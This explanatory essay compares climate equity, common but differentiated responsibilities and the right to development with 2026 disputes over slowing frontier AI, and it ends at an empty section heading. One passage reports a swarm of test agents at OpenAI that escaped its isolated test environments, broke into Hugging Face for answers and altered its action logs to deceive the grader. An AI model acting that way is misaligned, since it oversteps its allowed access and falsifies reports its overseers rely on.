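# Climate equity and the right to development as a model for disputes over limiting advanced AI

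## What are poorer countries being asked to give up?

Climate equity is a set of arguments about how much each country should do to limit climate change, given that some countries caused far more of it than others and some are far better able to act. A related idea is the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986. It is the claim that persons and peoples have a right to take part in development and to enjoy it. Governments of poorer countries (low-income and middle-income ones) have relied on both ideas in more than thirty years of climate talks, where richer states asked them to limit the emissions that came with growth. Since 2023, researchers, politicians and company heads have proposed slowing, capping or banning the most capable artificial intelligence. Some of these proposals would also bind countries that did little to build it, which makes the climate arguments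 a possible model.

### Frontier AI and the case for restraint

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time. A general system performs many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions, whereas narrow AI does one job, such as forecasting rain. Developers train a frontier model by running vast amounts of text and other data through specialised chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output is useful. Compute is the computing power used to train the model and then to run it. These models have improved quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, recalled that four years earlier models could barely write a coherent line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the major AI companies.

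Very few countries own much compute. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House report that puts the American share at 74 per cent of the world's compute. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts US compute at roughly 16 times China's. The two figures may have been calculated differently, but if both are roughly right, China has under 5 per cent, and all other countries, including Japan and those in Europe and the Gulf, share about a fifth.

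Those who want AI restraint (any deliberate slowing, capping or banning of the most capable systems) give several reasons. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) lists loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei that precautions would not be enough at the current speed. AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. And in July, a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) seriously overstepped its limits at OpenAI, the main rival of his company, Anthropic. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's ability to exploit software flaws when the agents found a shared channel between test environments that should have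 kept them apart. They broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers, and altered the record of their actions to deceive the automated grader.

The damage was small. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is right, countries that never trained a large model would bear some of that cost.

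### A common limit, a selective limit and a slower pace

Restraint can mean quite different things, and the price to a poorer country differs with each.

A common limit, such as a worldwide ban on training above a set amount of compute, applies to every country. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted an international agreement along these lines. American firms would have to stop something they are doing, while Kenya would give up an option it cannot use at present and whatever later frontier models might have brought it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. An American statute would not by itself stop a laboratory in another country, so the ban would become a common limit only if other governments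 adopted it too.

A selective limit binds some countries and leaves others free, so a poorer country bound by one gives up access to something that others go on using. American export controls on advanced chips are the main example, but models can be restricted too. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts such a case from June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went live on a Tuesday. By Friday the US Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter restricting access by foreigners, both abroad and apparently inside the United States, and the model was offline. Some of the letter's terms never became public. American users lost the model too, but the restriction itself applied to foreigners, and no foreign government had any part in it.

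Another kind of limit is a slower pace set by the leading firms, either by agreement among themselves or because their own governments require it. Poorer countries don't have to sign or stop anything, but they wait longer for each new model and have no say in how long. Amodei's proposals of late 2026 are the fullest example, although they also rely on a selective limit.

### Amodei's proposal

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He does not ask anybody to stop training models. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying,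 and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps, not necessarily in order. Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators standing access like an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this at once. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. In the last step, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, chiefly China, as far as compliance can be verified. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* lists four levels of such coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons at the bottom to a full pause at the top.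 The plan does include something like a common limit, in the form of a broad agreement on the overall rate of development, but Kumari reports that Amodei considers this much harder to reach than the narrower agreements because the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead, and writes that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* quotes a blunter line from later in the essay, that any global decision on pacing should be one that "protects the lead of the US and its allies". As Kumari summarises the reasoning, American firms can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed further. Amodei therefore asks Washington to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment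 to China, stop smuggling, close off remote use of data centres and guard against theft of models. He expects these measures to widen the lead over three to five years.

Amodei hopes for a delay of a year or two, but 80,000 Hours puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the American ones. Unless China slows down as well, the American lead would have to grow to allow that much time. An Anthropic policy paper on competition with China argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, about the delay Amodei has in mind. The slower pace at home therefore depends on a selective limit abroad. The New Indian Express columnist objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and pull further ahead at once. The columnist cites a mathematical model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the trailing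 player stops sprinting when its fear of catastrophe grows, not when its supply of chips falls.

Amodei has since made the domestic part firmer. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", repeated that the United States should keep its export controls, and outlined a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would cover only frontier companies. For an initial 60 to 90 days, they could not use a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Regulators would hold back models that crossed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, a method he prefers to caps on compute. Anthropic meanwhile delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

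Such a law would not apply to a small developer in Nairobi or Dhaka. The American Conservative objects to the scheme because heavy rules favor companies that are already large and are hardest for newcomers to meet. The magazine is referring to American start-ups, but if other governments copied the rules or had to accept them by treaty, the newcomers would include any company from a poorer country that got near the frontier.

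### The replies of September 2026

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days, according to The New Indian Express. President Trump rejected it. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The debate was different outside the United States.

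India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology answered that a country still behind the frontier had no reason to halt its own AI research. Kumari, in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, adds that the ministry takes the safety worries seriously and is tightening the rules for reporting incidents, and that it describes much of Indian work as applications and models for domestic needs. The scale is modest. By July the government's IndiaAI Mission had allocated 9.3 million hours of chip time, equivalent to about 1,060 chips running nonstop for a year. It had also selected 20 proposals for Indian-built models to support, including models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from the company Sarvam.

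The ministry's reason is that a pause aimed at frontier developers does not apply to India as long as the country stays behind them. Nobody there seems to have argued that a pause would be unfair to India, or that India is owed frontier AI. Sarvam already plans a model with a trillion parameters, and a common limit might well apply to a later one.

Two Indian business leaders went further than the ministry. Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely and says India should not wait for one. He would fund basic research across many fields rather than chase frontier models. Pratyush Kumar of Sarvam accepts that AI is dangerous but draws the opposite conclusion from Amodei. He calls AI a "weapon system" that rogue actors may use, and says India should therefore speed up and build its own defences.

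The BRICS group met in New Delhi on the same weekend. Besides China, India, Russia, Brazil and South Africa, it now includes Indonesia, Iran, Egypt and Ethiopia, as well as two rich Gulf states, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so not all its members are poorer countries. Its leaders issued their New Delhi Declaration at around the time Amodei published, so it is probably not a response to him, but it shows what these governments wanted from AI before anyone asked them about pacing. In the passage quoted by The Irish Times, the leaders refer to "immense opportunity" for growth and to cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, and they mention safety and reducing risks in the same sentence. ITWeb, a South African technology publication, lists the dangers they named: security threats, failures of data protection, cybercrime, disinformation, hate speech and deepfakes. Most of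 these are harms from AI that people already use, and ITWeb's list does not include loss of control, Amodei's chief concern.

The following day, Xi Jinping offered some of that access, saying China would help set up a BRICS open-source community for AI, support work on large language models and run training courses. Chinese companies mostly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models on their own servers. A ministry in Addis Ababa that downloaded a model could keep using it whatever restrictions the US Commerce Department set out in its letters.

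South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, came closest to agreeing with Amodei. He backed external checks and government oversight of AI companies, and he proposed that BRICS create an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. He also said that countries should neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly, and spoke of using it to reduce poverty and inequality. In the remarks The Irish Times reported, he supported the evaluators in Amodei's plan but did not endorse a slower pace or the American lead.

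Beijing objected outright, with foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The Korea Times also quotes an editorial in the state-run Global Times that dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for containing China, and reports that the security official Chen Yixin, in an essay of his own, accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Chinese officials had made similar objections before anyone proposed pacing. *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (Global Times, 2025) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman promised to defend China's "right to development" in May 2025, when Washington warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips. *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"* (Bishop, 2025) reproduces a commerce ministry statement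 complaining that the United States was depriving other countries of the right to develop advanced chips and AI. Both complaints concern limits on some countries only, so they don't show how China would respond to a limit that applied to every country.

### The climate comparison as an argument

Almost all states negotiate over greenhouse gases under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), adopted in 1992. Its central principle of fairness is common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), which means that all states must act on a shared problem, but not equally, because they contributed differently to it and have different means. *Common but Different Futures* (Ray, 2021) traces the principle from the Rio Declaration of 1992 to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and credits it to the G77 bloc of developing countries, led by China and India. The principle rests on a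 country's accumulated emissions and its capacity in money and technology. The Kyoto text did not expressly tie the principle to past emissions, mainly because wealthier countries objected. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own pledge in light of its "national circumstances".

Carried over to AI, the reasoning would run like this:

1. Advanced AI creates a danger that all countries share, wherever its developers are.
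2. A few countries have caused nearly all of that danger.
3. Those countries are on the whole rich, and many of the others are poor and need development.
4. Restraint requires all countries to hold back.
5. When a danger is shared but causation and wealth are unequal, those who caused little of it and have little should not carry the same burden as the rest.
6. Therefore poorer countries should not have to accept the same limits on AI as the countries that built it, at least not without something in return.

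Premise 5 is CBDR, so anyone who rejects CBDR for the climate will reject it for AI. The other premises are claims about AI, and the dispute of September 2026 already gives some reason to doubt them. The figures on compute favour premise 2, but they measure who could build frontier AI rather than who has created a danger. China fits premises 2 and 3 badly because it speaks as a developing country but is close behind the frontier in developing AI. Premise 1 has less support among BRICS leaders than in California, if ITWeb's list is a guide.

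The main problem is premise 4, which holds only for a limit common to all countries. Amodei's slower pace would bind American firms, and India's ministry was right that it required nothing of India. Export controls restrict other countries but don't limit AI development in the country that imposes them. The natural complaint against them is discrimination, which is what Beijing alleged. The climate argument as stated therefore applies fully only to a worldwide cap or ban. Amodei thinks this form of restraint is the hardest to achieve, and the Indian, South African and Chinese replies did not address it.

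People compared climate and AI before this dispute began, but the early comparisons addressed other problems. Trisha Ray, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, discussed unequal AI capacity and the emissions from AI itself. She noted that only two of the top ten countries in a 2020 index of governments' readiness for AI lay outside North America and Europe, and that research, investment and data centres were concentrated in the same few places. She recommended that developing countries explore CBDR "in the context of the climate costs of AI", so that richer states and large companies would not write the rules on this without them. Her argument contains something like premises 2 and 3, but the shared danger in it is warming, and she feared that poorer countries would get too little AI, not that anyone would tell them to stop building it. Cecil Abungu, Michelle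 Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan later wrote about catastrophic risk from AI itself, and about the influence that countries of the Global South might have over how the world governs it.

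## Does the right to development cover advanced AI?

CBDR is a rule for sharing a burden, so it applies once governments agree that there is a burden to share. The right to development lets poorer countries object before then, because if people have a right to develop, some limits wrong them no matter who caused the danger. Chinese officials have already used the phrase "right to development" against American chip controls. But frontier AI is at most a means to development, so anyone who invokes the right on behalf of AI has to show why that right extends to this particular means.

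### Founex, Stockholm and the 1986 Declaration

The dispute over environmental limits on development predates the climate talks. In June 1971 a panel of experts met at Founex, near Geneva, to prepare for the UN's first large environmental conference, held in Stockholm the next year. Many poorer countries suspected the conference would produce new reasons to hold back their industry. The panel replied that these countries' worst environmental problems, such as dirty water and disease, came from poverty, so development was mostly the cure. It also warned that rich countries could use environmental standards as trade barriers.

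Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, made a similar argument at Stockholm. "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?" she asked. Her point was that villagers who lived off the forest would keep stripping it until they had another livelihood. In the same speech she said that India did not wish to impoverish the environment any further, though people often cite her question as a defence of growth at any price.

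Neither Gandhi nor the Founex panel based the case on a human right to development. According to Subedi's *Declaration on the Right to Development*, the Senegalese jurist Kéba M'baye first proposed such a right in 1972, and the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights legally recognized it in 1981. Newly independent states wanted the right because they had found that political independence did not bring economic independence. At the UN, this led to the General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986), which passed by 146 votes to one. The United States voted against it, and Britain, West Germany, Japan, Israel and four Nordic countries abstained.

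The drafters disagreed about who would hold the right. Northern governments thought all human rights belonged to individuals, while Southern governments thought this one belonged to peoples (Mussi, 2026, *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*). As a compromise, Article 1 gives it to "every human person and all peoples", who may take part in development, contribute to it and enjoy it. Article 1 doesn't list states, but Article 2 gives them a right and a duty to make development policies for the well-being of their whole population. Subedi thinks the Declaration can be interpreted as making states right-holders too. China's complaint about chips depends on that interpretation, because it was one state's complaint about another.

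The main duty falls on each person's own state. Article 8 requires it to ensure equal opportunity in access to basic resources, education, health services, food, housing and employment. Other states must cooperate, help remove obstacles to development and help provide poorer countries with "appropriate means and facilities". The Declaration is not legally binding, and it does not specify amounts or list steps.

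### The right in the climate treaties

Principle 3 of the 1992 Rio Declaration brought the right to development into environmental diplomacy. It requires states to fulfil the right "so as to equitably meet developmental and environmental needs of present and future generations". A government that cites Principle 3 against a limit on AI therefore also has to consider how AI without that limit might affect future generations.

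The UNFCCC, which governments signed at the same conference, is more cautiously worded. In Article 3.4 the parties "have a right to, and should, promote sustainable development". This is a right of states to promote sustainable development, and the phrase "right to development" does not appear. Article 4.7 has been more useful to poorer countries in negotiations. Under it, how far they carry out their commitments depends on whether richer countries deliver money and technology. It also recognises development and ending poverty as their "first and overriding priorities". A similar clause in an AI treaty would let Kenya or Bangladesh suspend its commitments if the promised help did not arrive. But Article 4.7 applies only to the UNFCCC, so states would have to negotiate such a clause again for AI.

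### American objections and the draft covenant

The United States joined the consensus at Rio but filed a separate statement that development is a goal, not a right, and that reaching it depends largely on respect for the human rights already in the Universal Declaration. A year later, at a world conference in Vienna, it accepted a text that calls the right universal and inalienable. But in December 2008 it was one of four countries that voted against a General Assembly resolution raising the prospect of a binding instrument, while 182 voted in favour. Mussi notes that it is still disputed whether the right creates an enforceable duty to increase aid.

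The American position on technology is even clearer. Xinhua's *U.S., Israel vote against almost universally accepted UN resolution* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the American delegate rejected passages in a UN declaration on cities that called for cheap finance and for technology transfer to developing countries. The declaration was not about the right to development, but a government that claimed a right to chips or model weights could expect a similar refusal.

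Supporters of the right want a treaty. A UN working group finished a draft covenant in July 2023, which its chair presented in Akram (2023), *Draft international covenant on the right to development*. The Human Rights Council sent the draft to the General Assembly, which took note of this in its 2024 resolution *The right to development*, passed by 132 votes to 25 with 30 abstentions. Cuba, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, expected a complex negotiation, according to TWN, a news service that follows UN talks for developing countries. India supported early adoption of the covenant at a September 2026 meeting for the Declaration's fortieth anniversary, according to The Tribune's *India affirms commitment to inclusive development, international cooperation, multilateral reform*. Zhang (2026), *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development*, reports that China also wanted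 the work to advance. Mussi considers the draft's future uncertain and thinks negotiations could be long.

If states adopted the covenant, they could cite it both for and against restraining AI. Article 10 would forbid a state to impair the right directly, and the official commentary extends this to foreseeable effects abroad, which might include the effects of a chip embargo. A panel of experts could also review complaints that states, including those that never joined, had failed to cooperate, but it could not punish them. Article 24, on the other hand, would require parties to ensure that their decisions do not compromise the ability of present and future generations to develop. If Amodei is right about loss of control, an unrestrained race would break that rule. Mussi finds no explicit duty in the draft to transfer or redistribute resources, so a poorer country could at most use it to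 complain that others were blocking its access to chips, not to demand that they supply them.

### From a right to an end to a right to a technology

None of these texts gives people a right to a particular technology. To derive one takes an argument of roughly this form:

1. People are entitled to a certain end, such as a decent standard of living.
2. They need a certain technology to reach it.
3. Denying people something they need for an end to which they are entitled wrongs them, unless there is a strong enough reason for the denial.
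4. So denying them the technology wrongs them, unless there is such a reason.

Step 2 is true only if the technology has no adequate substitute. A patient with a right to treatment cannot insist on one brand of antibiotic when another works as well, provided the other is in stock and the patient can afford it. If the substitute costs more, the patient can still argue that whoever took the cheaper drug away should pay the difference. Much of the case for climate finance has this form.

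Fossil fuels easily passed the test in both 1972 and 1992. A country that wanted steel, cement, fertiliser, lorries and power at night had hardly any way to get all of them without fossil fuels. Hydropower required the right rivers, and nuclear plants required capital and engineers that few poor countries had. Solar panels cost far too much to supply a grid. Almost every country that had industrialised had burned coal, oil or gas to do it.

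The climate convention seems to follow similar reasoning. Its preamble accepts that developing countries' energy consumption will need to grow, but does not say the same of their coal use. Article 4.10 makes allowance for countries that rely on fossil fuels and have "serious difficulties in switching to alternatives". Developing countries therefore had a claim to energy, which extended to fossil fuels only while switching was too hard. As the alternatives became cheaper, the argument moved towards who should pay for the switch.

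Amartya Sen's account of development leads to the same distinction. *New Global Governance Window*, an essay that applies this account to AI, treats growth and industry only as means to people's freedom to live lives they have reason to value. On that view, nobody has a right to an AI industry as such, any more than to a steel industry. The essay adds that having a say in the rules for AI is a freedom that matters in itself, so a government could object to being excluded from the talks even if it needed no AI.

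### Using, building and waiting for AI

Whether AI passes the substitute test depends on what a limit would deny people. A limit could take away a system a clinic in Accra uses today, stop India from building its own systems, or stop all developers, including those whose models Ghana would have used, from building the next generation. How much AI adds to development in each case is partly an empirical question.

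A right to use existing systems has the best support. It is supported by the list in Article 8 of the Declaration and by the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty that, unlike the Declaration, binds its parties. Article 15 of the Covenant recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications, and Article 2(1) requires the parties to work towards such rights both at home and through international assistance and cooperation. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, conclude from these two articles that closing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries is a duty rather than charity. They propose judging AI arrangements by who benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a voice in setting standards and whether poorer countries gain capacity.

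This may overstate what the treaty requires. A patient can enjoy the benefit of a diagnostic model without her country owning one, and richer governments have generally denied that Article 2(1) obliges them to give any particular help. The United States, which has most of the world's compute, signed the treaty but never ratified it, so it is not bound by it. AI also requires things that people need more, such as electricity. Effoduh and colleagues themselves note that about 600 million Africans had none in 2022.

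Still, withholding a tool that already works does harm. *New Global Governance Window* gives the examples of AI that helps distribute vaccines or raise crop yields. A worldwide cap on training new models would leave such tools in use, so it would not infringe a right to use them. A selective limit, such as the US Commerce Department's decision to cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5, could infringe that right. Even then, how serious the wrong is depends on what substitute is available. If the clinic in Accra can do the same work with a free Chinese model, the American restriction causes it some delay and trouble but does not stop its development.

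A right to build one's own AI has weaker support in the texts. It can draw on Article 1, under which people may contribute to development as well as enjoy it, and on the right of states to choose their development policies. Article 1 also links development to self-determination and to sovereignty over natural wealth and resources, though chips and trained models are hardly natural resources. Buying or downloading a model is a good alternative to building one only if the supply is reliable. Fable 5 was offline within days of its launch, and a service that a foreign government can switch off that quickly is a poor substitute for one's own. An open-weight model is safer because nobody can take back a copy, but its developer may decide not to publish the next version.

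Large companies also have little commercial reason to build AI for some uses. Effoduh and colleagues mention Masakhane, a collective of African researchers who share data and models for African languages such as Yoruba and Zulu. The need to build these models is real, but they would probably fall well below a cap aimed at frontier training.

Under Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration, states may exploit their own resources according to their own policies, but they must ensure that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. If the same principle applied to frontier AI, a government would have no right to build a system that could endanger people in other countries. India would be within its rights to allow Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model unless there were good grounds to think it dangerous, and the same grounds would have to apply to an equally capable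 American model.

The claim that somebody should build future systems has the least support, yet a worldwide cap would affect it most. Under a cap, Kenya would mainly lose the use of later models from California or Hangzhou. Article 15 of the 1966 treaty obliges its parties to take steps for the development and diffusion of science, but this is a duty to support science in general, and each state may decide what to fund. Nobody can show that an unbuilt system has no substitute, either, because nobody knows what it would do.

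Someone with an incurable disease may object that nothing can substitute for a future model that would find her cure. Her loss would be a serious drawback of restraint, and governments considering a cap should weigh it. But it is hard to name anyone who owes her the model, and on Amodei's account the same system might endanger her life. The UN committee that monitors the 1966 treaty advised in 2020 that states should apply precaution where science threatens serious and irreversible harm, so the right to share in science does not rule out limits on science.

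The climate case also differed in that poorer countries objected that rich ones wanted to deny them coal after using it themselves for more than a century. Under a worldwide cap on advanced AI, nobody would have the forbidden systems. People in poorer countries might need such systems more, but they could not complain that others were keeping the systems for themselves.

### What governments and UN experts have asked for

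At the anniversary meeting in September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI had "enormous potential to improve lives" but could also drive exclusion and division, as allAfrica and Zhang both report. In the remarks they quote, he worried about unequal access but did not discuss whether to limit the most capable systems. Sun Lei, the head of China's delegation, called for joint efforts on the challenges of AI and opposed unilateral sanctions.

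The Human Rights Council also has an Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development, a panel of five independent experts. In October 2025 it considered a climate finance study that examined carbon markets as a possible source of income for indigenous peoples and of funding for climate adaptation in developing countries, according to UN Geneva (2025). In a United Nations transcript of the Mechanism's April 2026 session, a speaker describes the right in terms of participation, equity, accountability and international cooperation. These principles are of some use for judging how governments make decisions about AI, but of little help in working out how much AI anyone is owed.

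Cuba made a more specific demand on 25 November, when the Assembly's economic committee voted on a Russian draft about AI governance. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating and using AI and in setting the rules for it. The draft passed by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Many of the objections concerned procedure, so the count is poor evidence of what states think about a right to AI. Zambia abstained because the least developed countries had no secure funding to take part in the next round of talks. Funding to attend is a more modest request than frontier AI, and the Declaration's language on participation supports it directly.

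### Vagueness and abuse

Critics of the right to development say it is too vague to decide a dispute. Mussi cites scholars who find its content abstract and hard to turn into duties, and Subedi concedes that "development" means different things at different times and places. Two governments could cite the same article, one to demand chips and the other to demand a ban on superintelligence. Members of the Expert Mechanism disagree. Its chair, Mihir Kanade, said in 2022 that the vagueness was a myth, since the main features of the right follow from the wording of Article 1.

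A case from Kenya is better evidence than either opinion. The Kenyan government had moved the Endorois, a pastoral people, off their ancestral land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve. In 2009 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled against Kenya, holding that the right to development requires both a fair process and a real benefit, and that a state violates it if either is missing. A tribunal can therefore apply the right when a government takes something definite from a definite group. But the Commission did not fix a level of development that would satisfy the right, and a cap on compute takes away something far less definite than land. The requirement of a fair process is easier to apply to a cap. If a few governments settled a worldwide cap and imposed it on everyone else, the others could fairly object that they had taken no part in the decision, whatever its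 merits.

Others distrust the right because of the governments that invoke it. A state can call its plans "the people's development" and use them to excuse censorship or forced removals. The political scientist Jack Donnelly attacked the right as early as 1985, in the article *In Search of the Unicorn*. The sponsors of the UN Human Rights Council's draft resolution *The contribution of development to the enjoyment of all human rights* (2025) include Belarus, China, Cuba, Eritrea and Venezuela, all of which jail their critics. A ministry could ask for AI chips in the name of development and use them to watch dissidents.

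The texts offer such a ministry no justification. Governments agreed at Vienna in 1993 that a lack of development does not justify curtailing other human rights. In the Endorois case, the people held the right and their own state was the defendant. The same was true in 2017, when the African Court ruled for the Ogiek, another Kenyan community. The 132 votes in 2024 also suggest that support for the right extends well beyond authoritarian governments.

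If persons and peoples hold the right to development, a government that invokes it abroad must be able to say what its own population will gain. *Forty Years of the 'Right to Development'* (Bafana, 2026) reports leaders' warnings that development has left the most vulnerable people behind. Under Article 2 of the Declaration, the aim is the well-being of the entire population, and a data centre that mainly served the security services would not advance that aim.

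## Do the countries that created the risk owe more?

The right to development gives poorer countries little claim to frontier AI itself, but they may have a better claim about who should pay for its risks. If a few countries built something dangerous, it seems fair that they should pay to make it safe, whether or not anyone else had a right to build it. Philosophers have debated this question for greenhouse gases since the 1990s, mostly comparing three rules: payment should come from those who caused the harm, those who gained from it, or those who can best afford it.

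### The rules for dividing climate costs

Henry Shue's *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) starts from a rule that parents everywhere teach their children: clean up your own mess. He argues that a party that gained an unfair advantage by imposing burdens on others without their consent must later take on extra burdens at least as large as that advantage. Industry made the North rich but damaged the atmosphere for everyone. The "polluter pays" principle that rich countries adopted in the OECD in 1974 is weaker than Shue's, because it only requires future prices to include the cost of pollution.

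Shue's second principle, ability to pay, is that when several parties are bound to contribute to a common endeavour, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. Suppose three people earn $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, and the poorest needs $750 to survive. If each gives a third of their income, the richest pays ten times as much as the poorest, but the poorest is left with $600, which is $150 too little to live on.

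Shue brings in the rule about benefit only when he answers an objection. Simon Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, treats it as a separate rule. Under this rule, people who benefit from a policy that harmed others owe something towards repairing the harm, even if they had no part in the policy.

Shue also argues for a guaranteed minimum. If some people lack the essentials of a decent life while others have far more than enough, it is unfair to ask the first group for sacrifices without guaranteeing them those essentials. He compares climate talks to asking a starving man to stop looking for food and help mend your roof, without promising to feed him. He concludes that, on any of his principles, wealthy industrialised states should bear the initial costs.

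### Ignorance, dead emitters and national guilt

A mill owner in 1850 could not have known what his coal smoke would do to the climate. Shue argues that it would be unfair to punish him, for example with triple damages, but fair to make him pay for the damage itself, because otherwise other people have to clean up after him as if they were his servants. Caney doesn't see why ignorance should excuse people from punishment but not from paying for the damage. He would excuse emissions before about 1990, which make up about 58 per cent of all emissions up to 2019. Shue seems to have the better argument where the polluter still has the profits, because paying then only gives back an advantage, but his argument is weaker where the profits are gone.

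Most of the early emitters are also dead. Shue answers that their descendants still benefit, since a baby born in Belgium in 1975 could expect better food, schooling and medical care than one born in Bangladesh, largely because Belgium had industrialised. Caney objects that without the Industrial Revolution, different couples would have met and had different children, so today's Belgians would never have been born and can't be better off than they would otherwise have been. Belgium as a country may still be richer than it would have been, but making it pay on that basis means living people pay for decisions they never made. Caney compares this to giving someone a worse education because an ancestor went to Eton, which he says nobody would think fair.

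The law professors Eric Posner and David Weisbach make a similar point in *Climate Change Justice* (2010). They think blaming "the United States" for old emissions is a form of collective guilt, because nations are not persons and many Americans descend from people who arrived late. In their view, rich countries may well owe poor countries help, but because of those countries' poverty rather than past emissions, and a climate treaty is a bad way to deliver that help.

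Yet people do inherit the obligations of their states. British taxpayers were still repaying First World War bonds in 2015, and few of them thought the debt was void because they had not voted for the war. But past emissions created such an obligation only if the emitters did wrong or kept an unfair gain.

Caney's own answer combines two of the rules. Everyone must keep within a fair quota of emissions, and those who have exceeded it since 1990 must compensate others. The most advantaged people must cover the share left by those who have died, were excusably ignorant or refuse to pay, and must build institutions that discourage cheating. He assigns these duties to affluent people wherever they live, so a rich person in India would owe more than a poor person in the United States.

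### Rio, the climate convention and American liability

The United Nations' Rio Declaration (1992) also combines causation and ability to pay, but less clearly. Under Principle 7, states have common but differentiated responsibilities "in view of the different contributions to global environmental degradation". Developed countries acknowledge a responsibility based on both the pressure their societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command.

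Under Article 3.1 of the UNFCCC, the parties should protect the climate "on the basis of equity" and according to their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, and developed countries "should take the lead". The convention notes only in its preamble that the largest share of past and current emissions came from developed countries. Neither the article nor the preamble requires anyone to pay compensation.

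The United States still worried that Principle 7 could be used that way. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental talks, the written US statement opposing a right to development also rejected any reading of Principle 7 that implied American obligations or liabilities, or that reduced developing countries' responsibilities. It accepted a special leadership role for developed countries, but based that role on their wealth, expertise and industrial development rather than on blame. Admitting liability could have exposed the United States to claims with no obvious upper limit, and lighter duties for developing countries would have favoured large competitors. The United States would probably react the same way to an AI treaty that blamed it for creating the risk.

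### The advisory opinion of July 2025

The International Court of Justice (2025) took up these questions at the request of the UN General Assembly. Its opinion is not binding, but the judges adopted it unanimously. They said that CBDR guides the interpretation of treaties and customary law but does not create new obligations. Under it, wealthy states must meet a more demanding standard than other states, whose own standard rises as they develop. Limited means do not give any state a general exemption.

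The Court did not accept "polluter pays" as part of the applicable law. None of the climate treaties contains it, and states have not agreed that it applies between them without a treaty. But the Court found that a state which breaches its climate duties is responsible under the ordinary rules of international law. A state does wrong by failing to take reasonable care to prevent significant harm, not by emitting greenhouse gases in itself.

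This duty begins as soon as there is a risk of significant harm, and it includes regulating private companies. If it applied to AI, a government could not excuse inaction by saying that OpenAI is a private firm or that no serious harm has happened yet. The opinion is about the environment, but the Court traces the duty partly to its 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships. That judgment held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. An AI system that escaped from an American data centre and disabled a hospital in Nairobi might fall under that rule.

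The difficulty would be evidence. In the climate case, nine scientists representing the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change explained their main findings to the judges of the International Court of Justice at a private meeting in November 2024 (Carbon Brief, *ICJ*, 2025). Judges in an AI case would hear much more disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. They might still require some precaution, since the court agreed that a careful state cannot disregard "plausible indications of potential risks".

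### AI without a stock of past harm

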